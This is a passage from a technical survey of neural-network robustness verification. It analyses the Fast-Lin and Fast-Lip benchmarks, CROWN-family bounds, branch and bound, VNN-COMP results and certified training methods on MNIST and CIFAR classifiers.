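|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 0.0142 | 21% | 5.2 ms |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0229 | 34% | 6.1 ms |
| LP | 0.0241 | 35% | 0.29 s |
| LP-Full | 0.0246 | 36% | 7.2 s |
| CLEVER (estimate) | 0.0385 | 56% | not reported |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0682 | 100% | 11.6 hours |
| CW attack (upper bound) | 0.0811 | 119% | not reported |

LP-Full took more than a thousand times as long as Fast-Lin and closed only about 4% of the gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the exact radius. Almost all of that gap therefore comes from relaxing each neuron separately, which both methods do, rather than from Fast-Lin's choice of parallel lines.

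Exact solving with Reluplex quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. On the two-layer network, with 20 hidden neurons, Reluplex took 38 seconds for the same task. Adding another layer of 20 neurons made it about 1,100 times slower, while Fast-Lin's time only doubled. Over the three targets, Reluplex needed about 29 hours per image on the three-layer network, or roughly 120 days of single-core time for 100 images.

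Because the exact radius is available here, we can separate the error of the bounds from that of the attack:

| Layers | Target | Exact radius | Exact ÷ Fast-Lin | Exact ÷ Fast-Lip | Attack ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | runner-up | 0.0415 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 2 | random | 0.0777 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.04 |
| 2 | least likely | 0.1171 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| 3 | runner-up | 0.0423 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
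| 3 | random | 0.0682 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| 3 | least likely | 0.1045 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.07 |

According to the abstract, the fast bounds are within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact radius. This is about right for Fast-Lin, although the factor reaches 3.4 for least-likely targets on the three-layer network. It holds for Fast-Lip only on the two-layer network. Fast-Lin's gap also grows as the target gets farther away, probably because a larger ball leaves more neurons unstable. The attack is much closer to the exact radius, averaging at most 19% above it.

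The other claim about exact solving is that the fast bounds are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. This understates the speedup on the three-layer network, where Fast-Lin was 3 to 7 million times faster.

### Larger networks

On the larger networks, the only upper bound on the true radius is the size of the adversarial examples. The $\ell_\infty$ averages for random targets were:

| Network | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP | CLEVER | Attack | Attack ÷ Fast-Lin |
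|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.00263 | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.03386 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.02428 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | – | 0.0793 | 0.1303 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.00000 | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | – | 0.0147 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 0.00000 | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | – | 0.0131 | 0.0187 | 20.7 |
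| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | – | 0.0112 | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

The last column gives an upper bound on how much a better verifier could gain. On the four-layer MNIST network, for example, the average true radius is at most 15.8 times the average Fast-Lin radius.

The gap between the attack's distance and Fast-Lin's radius grows with depth, probably mostly because the bound gets looser. From two to four MNIST layers, the attack's distance barely changes, but Fast-Lin's radius falls to about a quarter. If the true radius had fallen just as much, the attack would have to be nearly four times worse on the four-layer network than on the two-layer one, and the attack was never that far off on the toy networks. This is an inference, because no exact solver finished on these networks.

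The seven-layer CIFAR network has a larger certified radius and a smaller ratio than the six-layer one, but depth may not be the reason. Its layers are also half as wide, and Weng and colleagues trained each network separately. The MNIST networks all have the same width, so they give a cleaner comparison of depths.

The pattern is similar in the other norms. Here is the ratio of the attack's distance to the larger of the Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip averages, again for random targets:

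| Network | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 15.8 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 13.8 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 20.7 | 18.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 16.3 | 16.4 | 25.7 |

Weng and colleagues describe the bounds for large networks as non-trivial. They are all above zero, but their size is easier to judge in pixel values. If pixels range over an interval of length 1, as is usual, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Fast-Lin's average bound is then about eight steps per pixel for the two-layer MNIST network and less than half a step for the CIFAR networks. A typical CIFAR certificate in the $\ell_\infty$ norm therefore doesn't cover any other image that an 8-bit file could store, while the attack on the five-layer network needed a change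 of about six steps per pixel.

The $\ell_2$ certificates cover more. On the five-layer CIFAR network, the average certificate of 0.0765 allows any 380 of the image's 3,072 color values to change by one step each.

### Running times

The corresponding times, for random targets in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, were:

| Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.16 s | 0.22 s | 20.8 s |
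| MNIST, 3 layers | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 2.3 s | 3.1 s | – |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 26 s | 78 s | – |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 37 s | 119 s | – |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 11 s | 29 s | – |

Fast-Lin certifies the seven-layer network faster than the five-layer one because width affects its running time more than depth does. Its matrix products take about 27 billion multiplications per radius for the seven-layer network and 64 billion for the five-layer one, a ratio of 2.4. The measured times differ by a factor of 2.5.

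According to the abstract, results come "within tens of seconds" for networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons. This is accurate for Fast-Lin, whose slowest average in any norm was about 62 seconds. Fast-Lip took up to 126 seconds on the six-layer network, where its radius was less than a tenth of Fast-Lin's.

Fast-Lin's speed advantage grows in untargeted tests because the LP method must solve a separate program for each other class. On the three-layer MNIST network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the LP method took 50 seconds for the runner-up class alone and 227 seconds for all nine other classes. Fast-Lin took about one second in both cases.

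### The comparison with linear programming

According to the abstract, the fast bounds on larger networks are within 35% of the LP-based ones, usually within about 10%, and take 33 to 14,000 times less time. These ranges combine the toy and larger networks:

| | Toy networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall against the LP-based bound | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Largest speedup | over 14,000 | 3,305 |
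| Smallest speedup | 70 | 33 |

Most of the toy comparisons are with LP-Full, which was too slow for every larger network. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the two-layer network, the comparison is with LP, which gave the same radius as LP-Full in less time. This comparison has the smallest toy speedup, 70, but the speedup against LP-Full would have been about 560. All of the toy shortfalls above 30% are in the $\ell_2$ norm, where the LP-Full figures are questionable, as noted earlier.

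The minimum speedup is 33-fold because Weng and colleagues calculate each speedup for whichever of their two bounds is larger. In the $\ell_1$ norm on the two-layer MNIST network, that bound is Fast-Lip's, which took 1.17 seconds for runner-up targets, compared with 38.9 seconds for the LP. Fast-Lin took only 0.12 seconds, about 330 times faster than the LP, and its radius was 13% smaller.

In those $\ell_1$ tests, Fast-Lip also gave larger radii than the LP:

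| Target | Fast-Lin | LP | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lip's gain over LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner-up | 2.79 | 3.22 | 3.47 | 7.7% |
| random | 3.88 | 4.47 | 5.10 | 14.1% |
| least likely | 4.91 | 5.74 | 6.37 | 10.9% |

Lipschitz certificates such as Fast-Lip's can exceed the LP's optimum, but this advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. On the three-layer network, Fast-Lip's $\ell_1$ radius for random targets was 2.26, below both Fast-Lin's 2.60 and the LP's 2.92.

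The typical gap of 10% fairly describes the two- and three-layer networks. For deeper networks we have no LP result to compare with, so we don't know how much the LP would have improved the weakest certificates. Weng and colleagues put the LP's limit at around 4,000 neurons, counting 4,096 in the four-layer MNIST network, but by their own definition of a layer, that network has three hidden layers and 3,072 hidden neurons.

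### Where the simplest bound wins

Weng and colleagues conclude that their bounds are much better than the operator-norm bound. In the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms, this is true of every network tested. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the four-layer MNIST network is an exception:

| Target | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner-up | 0.110 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 1.242 |
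| random | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.892 |
| least likely | 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.207 | 2.445 |

For least-likely targets, the operator-norm radius is 15% larger than Fast-Lin's. The operator-norm radius is the margin at the image divided by a constant that holds everywhere, so it grows in proportion to the margin. It more than doubles when the target changes from the runner-up to the least likely class. Fast-Lin's radius grows by only 27%, because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable and loosens its bound.

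Weng and colleagues also state that the operator-norm bound quickly goes to zero as networks get deeper. But from three to four MNIST layers, the bound's $\ell_2$ average for random targets rises from 0.102 to 0.177. The four-layer network may have smaller weights, because they chose the weight decay separately for each network. The operator-norm bound takes almost no computation per image, so it makes sense to compute it alongside Fast-Lin and keep the larger radius.

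### CLEVER on the same networks

CLEVER's scores don't shrink with depth the way the certificates do. On the larger networks, its average $\ell_\infty$ scores for random targets are between 48% and 70% of the attack's distance, with no clear trend, while Fast-Lin's averages fall from 24% to around 5–7%. On the toy networks, CLEVER's averages are 53% to 57% of the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius. Weng and colleagues call this close to the true distortion, but that overstates the accuracy of an estimate that is too low by nearly half.

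None of CLEVER's averages in this benchmark exceeds the corresponding attack average. Individual scores could still exceed $r_0$, and so not be valid lower bounds, because a few such scores may not show in an average over 100 images. The benchmark doesn't report how many scores exceeded $r_0$.

CLEVER can also be less useful than a certificate even when it is valid. On the two-layer toy network, with runner-up targets and the $\ell_2$ norm, its average was 0.462, below the LP's proven bound of 0.481.

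### Larger certificates for defended networks

Weng and colleagues also computed certificates for MNIST networks trained with two defenses, defensive distillation and adversarial training. Distillation used a temperature of 100 (higher temperatures give smoother output probabilities). Adversarial training ran for 100 epochs on adversarial examples from 10 steps of projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. It lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3% for the three-layer network and from 98.6% to 98.1% for the four-layer one.

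The first column of numbers below is the attack's average distance on the undefended network. The other three are Fast-Lin averages, all in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

| Layers | Target | Attack, undefended | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | runner-up | 0.104 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| 3 | random | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| 3 | least likely | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
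| 4 | runner-up | 0.086 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| 4 | random | 0.130 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| 4 | least likely | 0.168 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

For random targets, adversarial training multiplied the certified radius by about 8 on the three-layer network and 14 on the four-layer one. Weng and colleagues take these increases as confirmation that the defense works, and suggest using their algorithms to evaluate other defenses. But a certified radius can grow because the network is more robust, because the bound is tighter, or for both reasons.

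The two-neuron network, with margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.5)+1$, shows that the certified bound can improve while the true radius stays the same. Fast-Lin certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.445 out of a true 0.5. If both hidden biases are raised from 0.5 to 1, neither neuron can switch off within 0.5 of the origin, so the margin there is the linear function $1+2x_2$. Fast-Lin then certifies the full true radius, which is still 0.5.

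Also lowering the constant in the margin from 1 to 0.9 reduces the true radius to 0.45, and Fast-Lin certifies 0.45. This network is less robust than the original but has a larger certificate.

Attacks on the defended networks would have helped separate the two effects, but Weng and colleagues report none. For the three-layer network with random targets, their attack on the undefended version shows that its average true radius is at most 0.148, and the certificate shows that the adversarially trained version's average is at least 0.173. If the two averages cover comparable images, adversarial training made this network at least 16% more robust. The results don't show how much of the eightfold increase in the certificate is due to robustness.

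The same argument works for the other two targets on the three-layer network. On the four-layer network, it works only for the runner-up class, where the certified 0.096 exceeds the attack's 0.086. It never works for defensive distillation, because all the distilled networks' certificates are far below the attack distances for the undefended networks. Those certificates are therefore consistent with no gain in robustness. Larger scores alone cannot explain the distilled networks' certificates, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant also multiplies Fast-Lin's bound on the margin by that constant, so the radius at which the bound reaches zero stays the same.

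Weng and colleagues describe the adversarially trained networks' certificates as close to the desired guarantee of 0.3, but the average is 58% of that for the three-layer network with random targets and only 32% for the four-layer network with runner-up targets. Training used attacks rather than certificates, so it did not guarantee robustness within a radius of 0.3.

The two sets of results for undefended networks also differ for Fast-Lip. The Fast-Lin averages match almost exactly, but on the four-layer network Fast-Lip's averages for all three kinds of target are larger in the main comparison than in the comparison of defenses. For random targets the averages are 0.00264 and 0.00145, and for runner-up targets they are 0.00219 and 0.00087. Weng and colleagues don't comment on the differences. Small changes in Fast-Lip's radius on this network are therefore weak evidence about a defense.

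### What the averages leave out

The paper's main table gives results only for random targets, but a real attacker would usually accept any wrong class. On the five-layer CIFAR network, the attack needed an average $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.0235 to reach a random class and 0.0095 to reach any other class. Fast-Lin's average fell less, from 0.00170 to 0.00136, so the ratio between attack and certificate was about 7 instead of 14. In both networks with untargeted results, Fast-Lin's untargeted average is almost the same as its average for the runner-up class, so the runner-up rows are the best substitute for the other networks.

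A ratio of averages can also hide large differences between images. Suppose the attack finds adversarial examples at 0.10 and 0.20 for two images, and the certificates are 0.05 and 0.01. The averages are 0.15 and 0.03, a ratio of 5, but the individual ratios are 2 and 20. The benchmark gives no spread for any of its averages.

The average radii leave out misclassified images, which makes sense because the network has no correct prediction to certify for them. A large average radius therefore doesn't show that a network is accurate. The omission hardly matters for MNIST, where the networks with reported accuracies classify at least 97% of test images correctly. The paper doesn't report the CIFAR networks' accuracy, and fully connected networks usually do much worse on CIFAR, so those averages may leave out a substantial share of the test set.

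Certified accuracy is more useful than an average radius for a deployed classifier. It is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a fixed radius. An average radius sets only an upper limit on this share. The adversarially trained three-layer network has an average certified radius of 0.147 for runner-up targets. At most 49% of the images in that average can have a radius of 0.3 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.147 even if every other image had a radius of zero. The same limit applies to untargeted certificates, because they must also cover the runner-up class. For the four-layer network, the limit is 32%. The actual shares could be as low as zero.

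## Tightening a bound that is too small

Suppose Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 0.02, the best attack finds nothing closer than 0.13, and we need 0.05. The certificate may be too small because the bound is loose, and we can tighten it in several ways. Changing the lines that bound each ReLU from below takes about twice as long as Fast-Lin. Optimizing those lines takes many bounding passes, and splitting neurons into cases can take minutes per image. If none of these methods certifies 0.05, we can train a different network that is easier to certify.

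### A different lower line for each neuron

Fast-Lin makes each unstable neuron's lower line parallel to its upper one, although any slope $a$ from 0 to 1 would be valid. CROWN, the method by Zhang and colleagues, instead picks the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac12\,a\,l^2+\tfrac12\,(1-a)\,u^2 .$$

It is linear in $a$, so its minimum is at an endpoint, with slope 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. The lower line therefore treats a neuron that is mostly on as always on, and one that is mostly off as always off. The upper line stays the same.

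DeepPoly uses the same relaxation but comes from abstract interpretation, a general technique for analyzing programs. For every neuron it stores an interval and two linear inequalities in terms of the previous layer, and it substitutes these inequalities backward as CROWN does.

On two of the larger networks from the 2018 benchmark, with the same images and random targets, the new slopes gave these average radii:

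| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Time relative to Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | $\ell_2$ | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | $\ell_1$ | 1.58 | 1.88 | 19% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | $\ell_2$ | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 1.7 |
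| CIFAR, 7 layers | $\ell_1$ | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 1.7 |

The extra time comes from keeping separate coefficients for the lower and upper bounds. The gain is small compared with the gap that remains. For the four-layer MNIST network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack's average distance is 15.8 times the Fast-Lin average and 13 times the CROWN average.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a parabola as the lower bound. If it curves upward and the upper bound stays linear, minimizing the margin of a network with one hidden layer is a convex problem, which they solved by projected gradient descent. This gave some of the largest certificates on the small networks. But a parabola can't give a larger certificate than the triangle linear program (LP) with the same intervals, because the LP already uses the ReLU itself as its lower bound.

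### Less area can mean a smaller radius

CROWN's rule makes the certificate worse on the two-neuron network, with $z_1=x_1+x_2+0.5$, $z_2=x_1-x_2+0.5$ and margin $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)+1$. Above an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25 around the origin, both neurons have $l=0.5-2\epsilon$ and $u=0.5+2\epsilon$. Since $u$ is always larger than $|l|$, the first neuron gets slope 1. The second lowers the margin and keeps its upper line. The bound works out to

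$$g\ge 1.25-3\epsilon,$$

which reaches zero at $\epsilon=0.417$. Fast-Lin certifies 0.445, and the true radius is 0.5.

At radius 0.4, a lower line with slope 1 leaves an area of 0.045 below the first neuron's ReLU, while Fast-Lin's slope of 0.8125 leaves 0.195. The smaller area does not help here. The line with slope 1 is exact wherever $z_1$ is positive, but it falls furthest below the ReLU at $z_1=-0.3$, where the worst input for this bound lies. With slope 1, $x_1$ also no longer cancels between the two neurons, which leaves a coefficient of 0.1875 that the adversary can exploit.

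The area rule treats each neuron separately, without accounting for what the rest of the network does with its output. It works well on average, as the table shows, but isn't guaranteed to improve the bound for a given image. Both bounds are valid, so if time allows, we can compute both and keep the larger radius.

### Optimizing the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so we can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. α-CROWN (2021) does this by repeatedly computing the bound, differentiating it with respect to each slope, moving the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1.

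At radius 0.4 in the example, the bound as a function of the first neuron's slope $a$ is

$$-0.3+0.5a\ \text{ for } a\le 0.8125,\qquad 0.35-0.3a\ \text{ for } a\ge 0.8125.$$

Starting from CROWN's slope of 1 with a step size of 0.25, gradient ascent gives:

| Step | Slope $a$ | Bound on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.0725 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
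| 5 | 0.825 | 0.1025 |

The search overshoots the peak and comes back, but every row gives a valid bound and we keep the best. With smaller steps, the bound approaches 0.10625, the LP's value. The best slope in this network equals Fast-Lin's at every radius above 0.25, so α-CROWN again certifies 0.445.

With one hidden layer, α-CROWN can at best match the LP bound. In deeper networks, it can give a tighter bound than an LP whose hidden intervals are fixed. α,β-CROWN optimizes the bounds of the hidden layers together with the final one, as its developers explain in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The derivative then also passes through $l$ and $u$, so the search can tighten the hidden intervals that affect the margin most.

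If we add a second hidden layer to the example, with a neuron whose pre-activation is $g$, and take radius 0.43, CROWN's slope gives this neuron a lower limit of $1.25-1.29=-0.04$, which makes it unstable. The best slope gives 0.035, which makes it always on. An LP at the output that uses the limit of $-0.04$ must relax the neuron to a triangle, which allows outputs larger than the input. With the optimized interval, the neuron's output equals its input, so the LP needs no relaxation for it.

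CROWN's fixed rule already shows the effect. On the three-layer MNIST network, the LP with Fast-Lin's hidden intervals certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0243 and took 53 seconds per image. CROWN certified 0.0258 in 1.4 seconds. The two papers used different processors, but that hardly explains an almost 40-fold difference in running time.

The tightened bound can't exceed the one from the LP that also solves for every hidden interval. This limit is the relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues measured. Joint optimization isn't convex, so gradient ascent may not reach it.

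### Splitting neurons into cases

Getting past the barrier requires splitting the problem into cases. Branch and bound splits on one unstable neuron at a time, discards every case with a positive bound and splits the rest again. Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, but they solve a linear program for every case. α,β-CROWN bounds each case using only matrix products, so a graphics card can process many cases at once.

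In the two-neuron network, splitting the second neuron raises the certified radius from 0.445 to the full 0.5, by the two-case argument given earlier.

This only works if we choose the first neuron's slope again after splitting. At radius 0.45, if that neuron keeps Fast-Lin's slope of 0.778, the "on" case has a bound of $-0.011$, the same as before the split. With CROWN's slope of 1, which was the worse choice for the unsplit problem, the bound rises to 0.1.

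Splitting the first neuron instead is a waste of effort, and it also shows what β-CROWN is for. In the "off" case we may set the first neuron's output to zero, but we also know that $z_1\le0$. Plain bound propagation ignores that second fact and lets the input range over the whole box. β-CROWN puts it back in with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$. Because $\beta z_1$ is never positive in this case, adding it to the lower bound keeps the bound valid:

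$$g\;\ge\;1-d(z_2-l)+\beta z_1 .$$

In the "on" case we subtract $\beta z_1$ instead. The method optimizes $\beta$ by gradient ascent along with the slopes. At radius 0.45, the bounds are:

| Neuron split | "On" case | "Off" case |
|---|---|---|
| First, ignoring the sign of $z_1$ | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| First, with the best $\beta$ | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Second, with the best slope | 0.1 | 1 |

Splitting the first neuron without $\beta$ gives a worse bound than not splitting. Including $\beta$ only restores the bound we had before the split, and the radius stays at 0.445.

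The choice of neuron matters because a split that doesn't tighten the bound still doubles the work. A quick rule is to split the neuron whose upper line subtracts the most from the bound. In this example, that is the second neuron, because the bound uses the first neuron's lower line, which passes through the origin and subtracts no constant. A slower rule is to try several neurons, bound both cases of each, and keep the best.

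A solver can get a tighter bound from each split by recomputing the other neurons' intervals. At radius 0.4, if the first neuron is off, then $x_1+x_2\le-0.5$, so $z_2$ is at least 0.2. The second neuron is then always on and needs no relaxation. The α,β-CROWN team added such a procedure, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. They report that it cut the problem size and running time by more than half in one application, proving that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

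Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra linear constraints that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The constraint $h_2-h_1\le0.8$, which solved the example at radius 0.4, is a cut. Branch and bound can also produce cuts. If it proves that no adversarial example has neurons $r$ and $s$ both on, then the on/off variables of any adversarial example satisfy $a_r+a_s\le1$, and the solver can use this constraint in every other branch. The α,β-CROWN tool uses both kinds of cut. NeuralSAT, another tool, uses a related idea from logic solvers. It records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out so that it doesn't explore them twice.

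For networks with few inputs, it can be better to split the input box. If we cut the example's box at $x_1=0$, both neurons are always on in the right half for every radius up to 0.5. In the left half their upper limit falls from $0.5+2\epsilon$ to $0.5+\epsilon$, and plain Fast-Lin gives a positive bound at every radius below 0.5. One cut therefore certifies the full radius without optimization. Splitting every input is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels creates $2^{784}$ boxes. PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

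### How far the solvers get

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. On the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The overall rate is not very informative by itself, because 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Here are some of α,β-CROWN's results by benchmark. VGG-16 is from the extended track. The time limits for the fully connected classifiers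 and VGG-16 are averages from the 2026 competition, which used the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
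| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows progress since 2017. It covers the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks on which Reluplex could run for hours. Three tools solved all 186 instances, taking at most two minutes on each.

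The competition also includes networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like those in the hardness proofs. Three tools solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 safe instances. Good solvers can evidently handle problems of this size despite the worst-case hardness.

The VGG-16 result in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. The network is by far the largest, but some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The CIFAR-100 networks are a harder test, even though their developers trained them with CROWN, because the benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can certify. Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on this benchmark, more than α,β-CROWN's 129 answers. A second scoring rule rejected 19 of NNV's proofs, and the penalties put α,β-CROWN first on points.

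Another benchmark shows how much depends on unstable neurons rather than on what the network computes. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to replace an always-on neuron's output $z$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)+t,$$

which equals $z$ for every $t$ but contains two unstable neurons if $t$ lies inside the neuron's interval. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances and PyRAT 35%.

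*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances on 467 networks and an average time limit of a little over two minutes. α,β-CROWN came first again, ahead of vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. A two-person team built vibecheck, the new runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimized slopes and branch and bound.

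The tool SuperSimple gives some idea of how well a verifier can do without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the question. Without a graphics card, it came ninth of 13, partly because it entered every benchmark while the four tools below it entered only some. The ranking therefore overstates how well it does on any one problem.

### Training a network that is easy to certify

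None of these remedies does much for a large network with thousands of unstable neurons. The alternative is to include the bound in training. For an image of class $y$ with margins $g_j$ over the other classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-g_j}\Big).$$

Replacing each margin in the loss with its certified lower bound over the ball gives an upper bound on the loss at any input in the ball. The certified bounds are differentiable in the weights almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce this upper bound. The network then becomes more robust, easier to bound, or both.

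Wong and Kolter trained networks using the bound their method shares with Fast-Lin. This is slow for large networks because the bound needs a backward pass for each hidden layer. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) attributes to Gowal and colleagues, uses interval arithmetic instead. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its pre-activations have midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Computing these bounds for the whole network takes about as long as evaluating it twice.

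As a compromise, CROWN-IBP computes the hidden intervals by interval arithmetic and uses CROWN's backward pass only for the final margins. Early in training, when the intervals are too wide to be informative, this gives a more useful signal than interval arithmetic alone. Training can then shift gradually to pure intervals.

Training on tighter bounds usually doesn't produce better networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) review the evidence and report that training on tighter linear relaxations consistently does worse than training on intervals. They cite two explanations.

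The first is that tighter relaxations are harder to optimize, partly because they can be discontinuous. Under CROWN's slope rule, for example, a neuron with $l=-1$ and $u$ just below 1 has a lower line with slope 0, so the lower bound on its output is 0. When $u$ reaches 1, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to $-1$. A tiny change in a weight can cause this jump, and the gradient doesn't indicate that it is near. Interval bounds change continuously, but so does Fast-Lin's slope, so jumps can't be the whole explanation for the Wong–Kolter bound.

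The second explanation is that training with interval bounds changes the network until those bounds are tight. In the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic certifies only 0.25 because it doesn't account for the cancellation of $x_1$. Each weight on $x_1$ lowers the interval bound without helping the margin near the origin, so training would shrink these weights. If both go to zero, the neurons become $x_2+0.5$ and $-x_2+0.5$. The margin near the origin is unchanged, and interval arithmetic now certifies the full 0.5.

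The same pressure does damage when the weights that cancel are useful. Intervals penalize the absolute size of every weight, and the network may lose ordinary accuracy as a result. Recent methods therefore use only a small dose of intervals and combine them with adversarial training:

- SABR computes intervals over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the whole ball.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on adversarial examples and the interval loss.
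- CC-DIST and AD-CERT also use a teacher, which is a network already trained on adversarial examples. CC-DIST trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT its output probabilities.

Their training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case. The certificates are still valid, because a complete verifier checks the finished network. For AD-CERT that verifier is α,β-CROWN, so these results depend on all the remedies above.

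The table shows ordinary and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 that Melis and colleagues compiled for ReLU networks, at two $\ell_\infty$ radii.

| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
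| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller radius, mixing in adversarial training improved greatly on intervals alone. At the larger one, it raised ordinary accuracy by several points but certified accuracy by only about half a point. The newest methods differ by even less. A second AD-CERT run with the same hyperparameters certified 65.20% and 35.60%, so a lead of 0.3 points at 8/255 may be partly due to chance. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 5.4 points at 2/255, but they ran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings. The lead over CC-DIST's published result is 0.48 points.

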